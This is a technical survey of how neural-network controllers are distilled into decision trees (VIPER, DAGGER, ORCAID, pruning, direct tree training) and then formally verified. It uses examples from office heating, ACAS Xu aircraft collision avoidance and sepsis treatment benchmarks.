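# Extracting and verifying the policies of learned controllers, and carrying the methods from one safety-critical field to another

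## Learned controllers and the idea of extracting their policies

Policy extraction turns a machine-learned controller into a simpler one that people and proof tools can check. A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a program that recommends drug doses. Its policy is the rule that maps each state it can observe to an action. Machine learning often finds good policies, but it usually stores them in neural networks, and nobody can tell by reading a neural network what it will do in every situation. Extraction copies the network's decisions into a simpler structure, most often a decision tree. Engineers can then try to prove that the copy follows the safety rules.

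### A heated room as a decision problem

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) describes temperature control in an office in winter as a series of decisions fifteen minutes apart. The state is the room's air temperature. The controller also reads five disturbances, which are quantities the heating cannot influence: outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, solar radiation and the number of people present. The action is a pair of setpoints, or target temperatures, in whole degrees: 15 to 23 °C for heating and 21 to 30 °C for cooling. A policy for this room gives a pair of setpoints for every combination of the six readings.

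In most buildings, a conventional control loop adjusts the valves according to the gap between target and measured temperature, so a learned policy need not operate them directly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes several uses of learning, including tuning that loop, replacing it and choosing its setpoints. The physical plant stays the same in each case.

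The reward is a single number for each step that expresses what the designers want. An and colleagues penalize energy use, which they estimate from the distance between the chosen setpoint and the "off" setting, and discomfort, which is the number of degrees by which the room lies outside a comfort range (20 to 23.5 °C in winter). While people are present, energy has a weight of 0.01 and discomfort a weight of 0.99. In an empty room only energy counts. For an occupied office at 19 °C in winter, with a heating setpoint of 21 °C and an "off" setting of 15 °C, the reward is −(0.01 × 6) − (0.99 × 1) = −1.05.

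What the room does next is a matter of physics. The simplest useful description, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also give, treats the room as one store of heat:

C · dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q_heating + Q_indoor + Q_sun

Here T is the room temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, C the heat that the room stores per degree, and R the resistance of walls and windows to heat flow. The Q terms are the heat from the equipment, from people and machines indoors, and from the sun. An environment model specifies how the system responds to actions, and it can be an equation like this one, a simulator, or a table of probabilities.

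States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, according to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Air temperature meets this requirement only roughly. If two rooms are at 19 °C but one has walls still warm from an afternoon of sun, that room will cool more slowly, yet the equation above gives the same forecast for both.

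### What reinforcement learning produces

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that find a policy from rewards alone, without examples of correct actions. An algorithm tries actions, in a simulator or on the real system, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) point out in *ICU-Sepsis* that learning from rewards suits medicine, because a hospital record shows whether the patient lived but not which doses would have been best.

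The next reward can be a poor guide to the total, and the Q-function exists to deal with that. For a policy π, Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π(s′))

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. Suppose the occupied office from the earlier example is at 19 °C, warms by one degree per quarter-hour with the heating on, up to a setpoint of 21 °C, and loses half a degree per quarter-hour with it off. The controller can start heating now or wait one step. Over four steps, without discounting, the two choices compare as follows.

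| Quarter-hour | Heat at once: °C | Reward | Wait one step: °C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | −1.050 | 19.0 | −0.990 |
| 2 | 20.0 | −0.060 | 18.5 | −1.545 |
| 3 | 21.0 | −0.060 | 19.5 | −0.555 |
| 4 | 21.0 | −0.060 | 20.5 | −0.060 |
| Total | | −1.230 | | −3.150 |

Waiting looks slightly better over the first quarter-hour alone, but its total, or Q-value, is worse than the other action's by 1.92. This gap measures the loss from choosing wrongly. Some extraction methods use such gaps to decide which of the oracle's decisions are most important for the copy to match.

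Different training algorithms produce different kinds of controller. Some yield a network that outputs a Q-value for each action, and the policy is to take the action with the largest value. Others yield a network that outputs the action directly, or a probability for each action. The heating controller that An and colleagues started from had no policy network. It combined a learned model of the building with a random search through future setpoints. They ran it ten times through one simulated day with identical weather, and at one time step it had a more than 10% chance of choosing the lowest setpoint shown, 15 °C, and a more than 10% chance of choosing the highest, 22 °C.

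Inspecting a neural network is hard for a different reason, which is that its many adjustable numbers don't stand for anything an engineer could name. A network is a long chain of arithmetic in which each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before. In the most common design, the neuron passes the sum on if it is positive and passes zero if it is not. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-known networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, number 45, and that each has six layers of 50 neurons between five inputs and five outputs. That comes to 13,305 adjustable numbers per network and nearly 600,000 in all.

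Computing a policy's output for one state is easy, but it is hard to prove a statement about every state in a region, such as "with an obstacle straight ahead, the policy never chooses to go forward". Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that checking such a statement exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case, and that testing cannot rule out rare failures. The difficulty is scale, since proofs about small networks exist. Reluplex, an early solver for deep networks, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

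### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a chain of threshold tests on named quantities. In the office, one path might set the heating setpoint to 22 °C if people are present, the room is below 20 °C and the outdoor temperature is below 5 °C. Because the tests along a path only set upper and lower limits on single quantities, the states that reach the leaf at its end form a box, and a proof tool can check the boxes one by one. A tree that is easy to check this way can still be hard to understand. A person can always trace the tests that led to an action, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that no one could work through the whole computation of a deep tree unaided.

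The practice of training a simple model on the outputs of a complex one comes from model compression, in which a large network guides the training of a smaller or more structured model. Part of the rationale is that large networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent rules that smaller models can't. If so, a decision tree may be able to represent a good policy that no tree-learning method would have found on its own.

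Controllers raise a further problem, familiar from imitation learning, where an algorithm learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. A policy influences which states it meets, so after one mistake the copy may reach states that the expert never visited and the training data do not cover. This difference between the states in training and the states in use is a form of distribution shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a copy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For a controller that acts every quarter-hour, an error rate of 1% gives a bound of about 92 mistakes in a day's 96 steps, compared with about one if errors did not compound. The paper's remedy, an algorithm called DAGGER, is to run the copy, collect the expert's choices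 for the states the copy reaches, and retrain on the enlarged data.

Distribution shift also happens because the world changes, which no training procedure can prevent. Much research on sepsis treatment uses patient records from 2001 to 2012, which reflect the medical practice of those years.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, combined compression with imitation and proved properties of the resulting policies. They had found that an earlier method for training tree policies by reinforcement learning failed even on cart-pole, a textbook problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their algorithm, VIPER, instead trains a tree to imitate a trained network, using the network's Q-function. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the network's performance. The paper proves that the tree for a toy version of the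 video game Pong never loses and, using approximate equations of motion, that the cart-pole tree keeps the pole stable around the upright position. Both problems were small and had known dynamics, and were chosen to show that the approach could work.

### The pipeline

Later work varies the details but mostly keeps the same order of steps.

1. Train an oracle. The oracle is the trained controller whose decisions the extraction method copies. It may be a network or, as in the office, a learned model with a search procedure on top.

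2. Extract a simpler policy. The method collects many states, records the oracle's action in each, and fits a tree to the pairs. An and colleagues drew their states from the building's own records, with a little random noise, and recorded the setpoint that the oracle chose most often.

3. State a specification, an exact statement of what the controller must always, never, or with a given probability do. For the office, the setpoint must lie below the room temperature when the room is too warm and above it when the room is too cold. When the room is comfortable, the probability that it stays so must exceed a threshold that the building manager picks.

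4. Verify the extracted policy against the specification. The rules for a room that is too warm or too cold concern single decisions, and a check of the tree alone can settle them. The rule about staying comfortable concerns what follows from the decisions, so it also needs an environment model.

5. Repair what fails. A failed proof often yields a counterexample, a concrete state in which things go wrong. An and colleagues correct the offending leaf of the tree. Bastani and colleagues found a counterexample in their toy Pong game and removed it by making the paddle slightly longer, which changed the system and left the policy alone.

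6. Deploy. The tree can run in place of the oracle, as An and colleagues intend for a small computer in the building. Alternatively the oracle stays in service and the tree only helps to explain it, in which case a proof about the tree does not automatically cover the controller that acts.

### Three fields with a use for it

Controlling the heating and cooling of whole buildings is a larger version of the office example. The state is the temperature of each zone, together with weather and occupancy, and the action is a choice of setpoints. These choices mostly affect energy use and comfort. Buildings account for roughly 30% of the world's final energy use, and heating, ventilation and air-conditioning make up the largest share of that, according to *From Data to Valves* (2026).

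ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, advises an aircraft on how to avoid another, called the intruder. Its state has seven components: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The action is one of five advisories, either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained the ACAS Xu neural networks to reproduce a lookup table, which stores scores for every point on a grid of states.

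Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection injures its own organs. In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark of Choudhary and colleagues, each step lasts four hours. The state is one of roughly 700 groups of similar patients, described by 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory values. The action is one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and the reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

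The reasons for wanting a checkable policy differ between fields. Building engineers already have conventional controllers that work, and they want learning to reduce energy use and manual effort. After a field test in a house, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, estimated that a learned controller would take about one-third less engineering effort to set up in another house than model predictive control, which plans ahead with an engineered model. They also reported difficulty in starting the learned controller safely. Proving how the controller will behave before its first day of operation could help with this.

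In aviation, the need to extract policies comes from certification and hardware limits. A wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects evidence that a learned system behaves correctly across its whole operating range, which no finite set of tests can supply. The lookup table would by its nature meet this expectation, but it takes more than 2 GB even after heavy reduction, while Christensen and colleagues put the memory of a current flight management computer at 512 MB. Researchers are therefore looking for a compact policy whose every decision engineers can compare with the table.

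Doctors cannot test a learned policy on patients, so researchers estimate its value from past records. Gross (2026) notes in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* that these estimates have statistical error and come with no guarantee. Clinicians also need to understand a recommendation before they act on it, so readability matters more in medicine than in a collision-avoidance unit.

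All three problems fit the same mathematical frame, with a limited set of actions and consequences that unfold over many steps, but their environment models are based on very different things. Heat balance governs the room, and geometry and speed govern most of an encounter between two aircraft. The model of the sepsis patient is only a table of probabilities, which Choudhary and colleagues estimated from the records of about 17,000 people.

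## How a simple policy is extracted

The simplest way to extract a tree is plain imitation, which means letting the oracle run, recording the state and the chosen action at every step, and fitting a tree to the record. The tree usually comes from CART, a standard learning algorithm that starts with all the recorded states in one group and tries threshold tests on the inputs. It keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups most uniform in their actions, then repeats the process inside each group. One common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, equals 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of the group's states in which the oracle took action k. It is zero when the oracle took the same action in every state of the group.

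*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) still uses plain imitation for a team of cooperating agents that each have their own neural network. It fits each tree to 100,000 decisions from 1,000 runs. A tree limited to 15 tests on any path has about 1,800 tests in total, and one limited to 20 has about 4,200.

### Drift, and how DAGGER corrects it

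A copy's success is usually measured by its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the oracle. This share depends on which states are counted. Suppose the oracle in the office keeps the room between 20 and 23 °C whenever people are present. Its record holds almost no cold, occupied rooms, so a tree can match the record perfectly and still choose an arbitrary setpoint when people are present and the room is at 17 °C. A single poor decision overnight can bring the room to that temperature.

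An error rate of ε on the oracle's states can turn into T²ε mistakes over T steps, because the copy may err at any step and then face unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps, up to T of them. Ross and colleagues note that this bound is tight, since in some problems the loss does grow with the square of T.

DAGGER removes the mismatch by retraining on the states that the copy reaches. The oracle controls the system only in the first round. In later rounds the copy controls the system and the oracle only labels the states. The algorithm fits each new copy to the labelled states from all rounds so far, then keeps the copy that did best in validation. A variant lets the oracle make some decisions in the early rounds, because the first copies are poor and reach states that will not matter later.

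The guarantee for DAGGER is

J(copy) ≤ J(oracle) + u · T · ε_N + O(1)

Here J is a policy's expected total cost over T steps. ε_N is roughly the lowest disagreement with the oracle that any policy of the permitted kind can achieve, averaged over the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T. u is the largest increase in total cost that a single wrong action can cause if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the oracle with the copy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only when the two disagree, so T steps add at most uT times the rate of disagreement.

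Whether this bound improves on T²ε depends on how well the oracle can recover from a mistake. In the office, u is small because waiting a quarter of an hour before heating led to a loss of 1.92, and the oracle then brought the room back to temperature. In cart-pole, dropping the pole forfeits all later reward, so u grows with T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

### How VIPER weighs mistakes

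DAGGER counts every disagreement equally, and Bastani and colleagues found that its trees were much larger than necessary as a result. VIPER also uses the oracle's Q-function to price each mistake. Let V(s) be the total reward to expect if the oracle keeps control from state s onwards. The loss from the copy's choice is then V(s) minus the Q-value of that choice. VIPER replaces this by one weight per state, the loss from the worst possible action:

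weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

VIPER begins with an empty data set and the oracle as its first policy. In each round it runs the current policy several times, labels every state reached with the oracle's action, and adds the results to the data set. It then draws a training sample from the whole data set, giving each state a probability proportional to its weight, and uses CART to fit a tree to the sample. CART needs no change because the weights affect only the sampling. The tree becomes the policy for the next round. After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in cross-validation. For the Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten runs each.

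Suppose a car's controller can either coast or brake. On an empty road, coasting has a value of 10 and braking 9.9, so the weight is the difference, 0.1. Behind a stopped lorry, braking has a value of 10 and coasting 0, so the weight is 10. VIPER therefore draws each lorry state 100 times as often as each empty-road state. If the data contain 1,000 empty-road states and ten lorry states, the Gini impurity of the whole group is only about 0.02, so a test that separates the lorry states can reduce it by only that amount. After resampling, each kind makes up about half of the sample. The impurity is then about 0.5, the maximum for two actions, and the same test reduces it to zero.

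The weight is less precise when there are more than two actions. A state with action values of 10, 9.9 and 0 has a weight of 10 even if the tree's only errors are between the two good actions.

Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version called Q-DAGGER, which minimizes the weighted disagreement directly:

J(copy) ≤ J(oracle) + T · ε_N + Õ(1)

J is now the negative of the expected total reward, so lower is still better. T is again the number of steps, and Õ(1) is a remainder that grows with T at most through logarithms. The loss ε_N is still that of the best permitted policy over N rounds, but each disagreement is now weighted. For any chosen δ, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if N is large enough, on the order of T² times the square of the largest weight times log(1/δ).

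Q-DAGGER's bound in effect moves the factor u inside ε_N, where it matters only if the copy errs in critical states. In a task of 100 steps where one wrong move can forfeit the whole reward, u = 100. Suppose the copy disagrees with the oracle in 1% of states, all of them harmless ones with a weight of 0.1. DAGGER's bound then allows a loss relative to the oracle of 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, which is the whole reward, while Q-DAGGER's bound allows a loss of 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1.

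Counting how often a copy disagrees with the oracle can rank the worse of two copies higher. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which the oracle walks left along a chain of states and makes a different move at the end to collect a reward of T. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the oracle only at that last move, but it earns nothing. Another copy always goes right and disagrees with the oracle in a large share of states, yet it collects a reward just short of T at the other end. The average loss from a copy's actions, measured as V(s) minus the Q-value of the action it takes, is smaller for the second copy. Weighting each state by the loss from its worst action would still favour the first, because the worst action anywhere along the chain forfeits the whole reward.

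These guarantees do not cover VIPER's trees. The proof requires a convex loss, for which learning algorithms with guarantees exist, and the loss of a decision tree is not convex. VIPER is a heuristic based on a method that has a proof, so the evidence for its trees is how they perform. The term ε_N also depends on the kind of policy allowed. If no small tree can reproduce the oracle, ε_N stays large however many rounds the algorithm runs.

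The weight is also hard to compute in practice because many oracles have no Q-function. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trains one network to output action probabilities and another to estimate the value of a state, but neither gives a value for each action. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the action's probability as a substitute. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the network's two highest action scores. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network prefers its chosen action, which may not match how harmful a mistake would be, since a network can strongly prefer one action in a state where the choice makes little difference.

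### The first trees and their sizes

In the 2018 results, VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAGGER. On Atari Pong, with a state of seven numbers instead of the screen image, VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER 3,459, so VIPER's tree had to be about six times larger to gain the last point. In cart-pole, a three-node tree with a single test kept the pole up.

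The result was less encouraging for the simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot. Its actions are continuous forces, and a tree with one fixed output per leaf can only approximate them in steps. The extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

Later comparisons suggest that the weights matter less when the tree has to be small. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, found that small trees from VIPER performed about as well as small trees from a simplified version without the Q-values. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the theory of imitation assumes the copy can represent whatever the oracle does, which a tree with a size limit cannot. On a 12 × 12 grid world, VIPER used some of the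 small tree's few leaves to copy the oracle's moves on the right-hand side, an area the oracle often crosses but the tree never enters.

### Tests on combinations of variables

Much of the size of these trees comes from testing one quantity at a time. A rule such as "push right if the pole's angle plus half its angular velocity is positive" has a diagonal boundary, which these trees can only approximate with a staircase of tests. Oblique trees test a weighted sum of several quantities, so a single test can follow the diagonal.

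Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, combine oblique tests with continuous actions. Their method runs the oracle, groups the states it visits into clusters, and samples new states around the cluster centres with a little random noise, so that frequently visited regions do not dominate. The oracle labels these samples. To find each test, the method tries many random dividing planes and refines the best one by evolutionary search. Each leaf holds a linear formula for the action, and the method merges neighbouring leaves when a single formula can replace theirs with little loss of accuracy. The whole procedure runs inside a DAGGER loop. On Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the method produces two rules that perform as well as the network.

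Across nine control tasks, the ORCAID models matched or beat ordinary trees, which sometimes earned less than 75% of the oracle's reward. They were also much smaller in every task except half-cheetah, where the ordinary tree performed far worse. The best of the other methods was Cubist, an older rule learner, whose models performed about as well as ORCAID's but were consistently larger. ORCAID takes longer to run, about 30 minutes for half-cheetah compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that matching the oracle's actions more closely did not always increase the reward, because small deviations accumulate over a run.

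The claim that these rules are easier to understand is less well supported, because it rests on model size and the ratings of six large language models, with no human readers. On Hopper and half-cheetah, two of the most complex tasks, the language models rated ORCAID's rules slightly below ordinary trees. The rules are also harder to verify. The states that reach a leaf no longer form a box, since the limits apply to weighted sums, and merged leaves can cover several separate pieces. A proof tool then has to solve systems of linear inequalities instead of just comparing upper and lower limits.

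An easier way to get a diagonal boundary is to combine the right inputs by hand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a master's seminar project, added one input to the pole-balancing problem, the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. Engineers have long used this sum in conventional controllers because it indicates where the pole is heading. The project also added noise to the oracle's actions during recording so that the data would include recoveries from near-failure. A tree with at most seven tests per path then balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs.

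The tree's fixed outputs made its control rougher than the network's. The force switched direction rapidly and the pole swung between two positions instead of coming to rest, which would cause wear on a real machine. Al-Tamari and Kadour describe the bounded swing as mathematical proof of stability, but their evidence comes from simulation. They also report a swing of about ±0.5 radians, which conflicts with their rule that a run fails beyond ±0.209 radians.

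### Smaller trees at a known price

A small tree can also be made by pruning a large one. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extract trees with up to 1,024 leaves before pruning them. Their most effective method counts how often each node is used during simulated runs and removes the least-used nodes in batches. After each removal, it runs the policy again and measures the reward. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately.

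Even before pruning, the trees earned less reward than the oracle on the harder tasks. On half-cheetah the oracle earned 8,898 and the tree 5,023, and on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the oracle earned 3,917 and the tree 1,815. On simpler tasks their rewards were close. For the continuous version of LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land gently, the reward changed during pruning as follows.

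| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, and the scores vary so much from run to run that many of the differences may be noise. Still, a tree with 3% of the original leaves kept most of the reward.

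Pruning a safety-critical controller can remove a branch needed in an emergency, which is a more serious concern than noise. Ringer and Tokic observe that some rarely used nodes are crucial, and they rely on the reward check to protect them. But the average reward over simulated runs barely changes when the controller mishandles an emergency that occurs once in 10,000 runs. The branch for that emergency is also a first candidate for removal because it is so rarely used. Pruning therefore has to come before verification, since a proof about the unpruned tree does not carry over to the pruned one.

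An exact calculation can replace the simulated check if there is a complete model of the system. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, start from a Markov decision process with finitely many states and all probabilities known. A model checker, a program that calculates such quantities over every possible behaviour of a model, finds the best achievable value and a controller that achieves it. The user then chooses a tolerance ε, which here means the amount of value to give up and has nothing to do with an error rate. The tool looks for a small tree that satisfies

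|V(tree) − V(best)| ≤ ε

where V is the value from the initial state, for instance the probability of reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle.

Most of the reduction comes from leaving out decisions that make little or no difference. The tool drops states that the controller can never reach, states in which every available action is equally good, and states where even the worst choices from then on would change the outcome by less than ε. After building the tree, it tries replacing each lowest test with a single action, uses the model checker to calculate the value of each resulting tree, and keeps the best one that stays within the tolerance.

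Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hillside that must reach a repair site but has a 10% chance of sliding south at every move. The earlier version of their tool produces a tree with 33 nodes. The new version produces one with 21 nodes without any loss of value, and one with five nodes at a tolerance of 0.001. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. That route is slightly riskier than the best one, because the robot can slide into an obstacle on the way up.

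On 38 benchmark models, with a tolerance of 0.01, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes in 30 cases, including 18 with a single node. The largest reduction was from 171,373 nodes to one, for a protocol that shares a resource among five processes. Some of these reductions are due more to the benchmark than to the tool. In that protocol, for example, following one simple rule makes every other choice equally good.

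If the value is the probability of avoiding an accident, a tolerance of 0.01 permits one more accident in every 100 runs. The guarantee covers only runs that begin in the initial state and follow the model. In other states the tree's action may be arbitrary, and when that action is unavailable the controller picks one at random, although users can switch off the methods that depend on this random choice. Few learned controllers come with a finite model that is complete enough for the calculation.

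### Trees trained without an oracle

If a small tree cannot copy the oracle well, engineers can instead train the tree directly on the reward. The policy they train is then the one they read. This is difficult because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a tree's choice of which quantity to test cannot change gradually.

One early approach gives the learning agent extra actions that each reveal one more fact about the state for a small penalty, so that its sequence of queries forms a decision tree. The agent then has to act without seeing the whole state, which is a much harder problem. Kohler, Akrour and Preux showed in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) that deep reinforcement learning can fail at it even on toy tasks. The 2023 work on optimal tree policies uses an exact search, which finds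 better small trees than VIPER given enough time but, according to Kinská and colleagues, does not scale beyond depth three. *SPOT* (2025) also argues for optimizing the tree directly.

Two recent methods train trees with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. One, by Marton and colleagues, keeps a true tree with single-variable tests throughout training, and uses a smooth approximation of each test only to work out how to adjust it. A neural network estimates the value of states during training, but the policy is a tree. With redundant branches removed, the trees had about 50 nodes on average. They matched a neural network policy on cart-pole, with the maximum score of 500. On a pendulum task they scored −323, compared with −191 for the network policy and −854 or worse for extracted trees. Training is less stable than for a network, because a change to a test near the root can send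 most states down different paths.

Marton and colleagues' trees were small enough to reveal a fault in one agent's policy. The agent had learned to reach the goal reliably in a grid world with lava, but its tree showed that it was only keeping an empty space on its left and avoiding lava, and had never learned to look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had predicted from the tree.

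*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) rewrites an oblique tree as a neural network that computes exactly the same function, with one trainable number for each number in the tree. For tasks with a fixed list of actions, ordinary network training then adjusts the tree without approximation. On LunarLander, a 32-leaf tree trained this way did slightly better than a network with the same number of parameters. A tree from VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves to perform comparably.

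LunarLander with a fixed list of actions appears in several of these works, which allows a rough comparison.

| Source | Origin of the tree | Most leaves allowed | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marton and colleagues | Copied from a network | 32 | −197 | 241 |
| Marton and colleagues | Copied from a network | 256 | −150 | 241 |
| Marton and colleagues | Trained directly, single-variable tests | 128 | −57 | 241 |
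| Panda and colleagues | Copied with VIPER | 32 | 87 | 245 |
| Panda and colleagues | Trained directly, oblique tests | 32 | 253 | 245 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Copied from a network | 1,024 | 233 | 149 |

Directly trained trees outscored copied trees in every work that tested both. The copied trees' scores vary widely between works, and two trees with the same limit of 32 leaves are almost 300 points apart, so the results depend heavily on how carefully the researchers ran the copying method they used for comparison. Ringer and Tokic's tree even outscored its oracle, the network it copied. They suggest that the network had overfitted, adapting too closely to its training experience, and that the simpler tree generalized better.

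Direct training also has drawbacks. Panda and colleagues must fix the depth of the tree in advance, and they consider trees unsuitable for inputs such as images. The oblique tests in their trees raise the same difficulties for readers and proof tools as ORCAID's. Direct training also needs an environment in which a half-trained policy can make mistakes, and it does not help an engineer who must explain or check a controller already in service.

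### What every extraction method needs

Extraction starts from an oracle, which can be queried for an action in states it has not visited. DAGGER and VIPER cannot work without these queries, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues warn that their own method may drift without them. The oracle can be a neural network or a planning algorithm. When Bastani and colleagues found that neither their cart-pole network nor the tree extracted from it was stable in the engineer's sense, they extracted a new tree from a conventional planning algorithm. In building control, the oracle may also be a planner. A log of past decisions is a weaker source because it does not include actions for states outside the log. Medicine usually has only such logs, which show what doctors did but not what they would have done in other states.

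The choice of training states determines where the copy will be reliable. A simulator can supply the states that the copy reaches, but any errors in the simulator will affect the data. Without a simulator, adding random noise to recorded states extends the data a little. ORCAID adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to quantities scaled from 0 to 1. But noise that alters each quantity separately can produce combinations that never occur, such as strong sunshine at midnight, and a small tree may then use some of its few leaves to fit them.

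The last requirement is meaningful input variables, because a tree is only as readable as the quantities it tests. In the tree policies for cooperating agents, the most frequent test, at 18% of the total, is on the distance to the nearest target, which an engineer can easily judge. A test on the brightness of one pixel would be useless. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues' oracle used the screen image, while the tree used positions and speeds that a separate program had extracted from it. If that program misreads the image, the tree will act on the wrong state, and a proof about the tree alone cannot rule out this error.

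## How an extracted policy is verified

Once engineers have a tree that tests quantities they can name, they next need to prove that it meets its specification. Step-wise verification uses the tree alone to prove rules about single decisions. Closed-loop verification proves rules about the results of many decisions, and it also needs a model of the environment.

| Specification | Example | Usual method | Environment model |
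|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on single actions | In a room that is too warm, the setpoint lies below the room temperature | Leaf-box check | None |
| Robustness to sensor error | An error of up to 0.5 °C does not change the action | Distance to the nearest leaf with another action | None |
| Never reaching a bad state | The ball never gets past the paddle | Unrolling into constraints, or computing all reachable states | Equations or transition rules |
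| Stability | The pole settles in the upright position | Lyapunov function | Differential equations |
| Bound on a probability | The robot collides in at most 1% of runs | Probabilistic model checking | Table of probabilities |

### Single decisions: the leaf-box check

For each leaf of the tree, the leaf-box check first computes the leaf box, which is the intersection of the boxes that the individual tests on the path define. An and colleagues describe it as a union, but a state must pass every test to reach the leaf. The check then determines whether any state in the box falls under the rule and, if so, whether the leaf's action obeys it.

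In the office example, the setpoint must be below the room temperature whenever the room is above its comfort range, which ends at 23.5 °C. A leaf that covers room temperatures from 22 to 24 °C and chooses a cooling setpoint of 24 °C breaks this rule. At 23.8 °C the room is too warm but still below the setpoint, so the cooling stays off.

A check that looks only at leaves lying wholly above 23.5 °C misses this. The leaf's range starts at 22 °C, so the check skips it, and the tree passes. The correct test is whether the leaf's range overlaps the range where the rule applies:

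1. The overlap starts at the larger of the two lower limits, max(22, 23.5) = 23.5 °C.
2. It ends at the leaf's upper limit, 24 °C. Since 23.5 is less than 24, the overlap is not empty and the rule applies.
3. The setpoint must lie below every temperature in the overlap, so it can be at most 23.5 °C. The leaf's setpoint is 24 °C, and the leaf fails.

Setpoints are whole degrees, so 23 °C is the highest one that passes. Changing the whole leaf to 23 °C would also cool rooms between 23 and 23.5 °C, which are already comfortable. Adding a test at 23.5 °C to the tree avoids this, because rooms below that temperature can keep the old setpoint.

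The check is exact and needs a few comparisons per leaf. It fails only if some state in a leaf's box breaks the rule. That state may be one that never occurs, such as a hot afternoon in January, so a failure can be harmless. If the check passes, the policy follows the rule in every state, provided that the readings are correct.

### Robustness to sensor error

Sensors are never perfectly accurate, and a small error can push a reading across a threshold. Bastani and colleagues call a policy ε-robust at a state s₀ if it chooses the same action for every state in which each quantity differs from its value in s₀ by at most ε. For a tree, they calculate the largest such ε by solving one small problem for each leaf whose action differs from the one at s₀:

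minimize ε, subject to: s passes every test on the path to the leaf, and |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every quantity i.

This is a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software solves it quickly. The smallest ε over all these leaves is the robustness at s₀.

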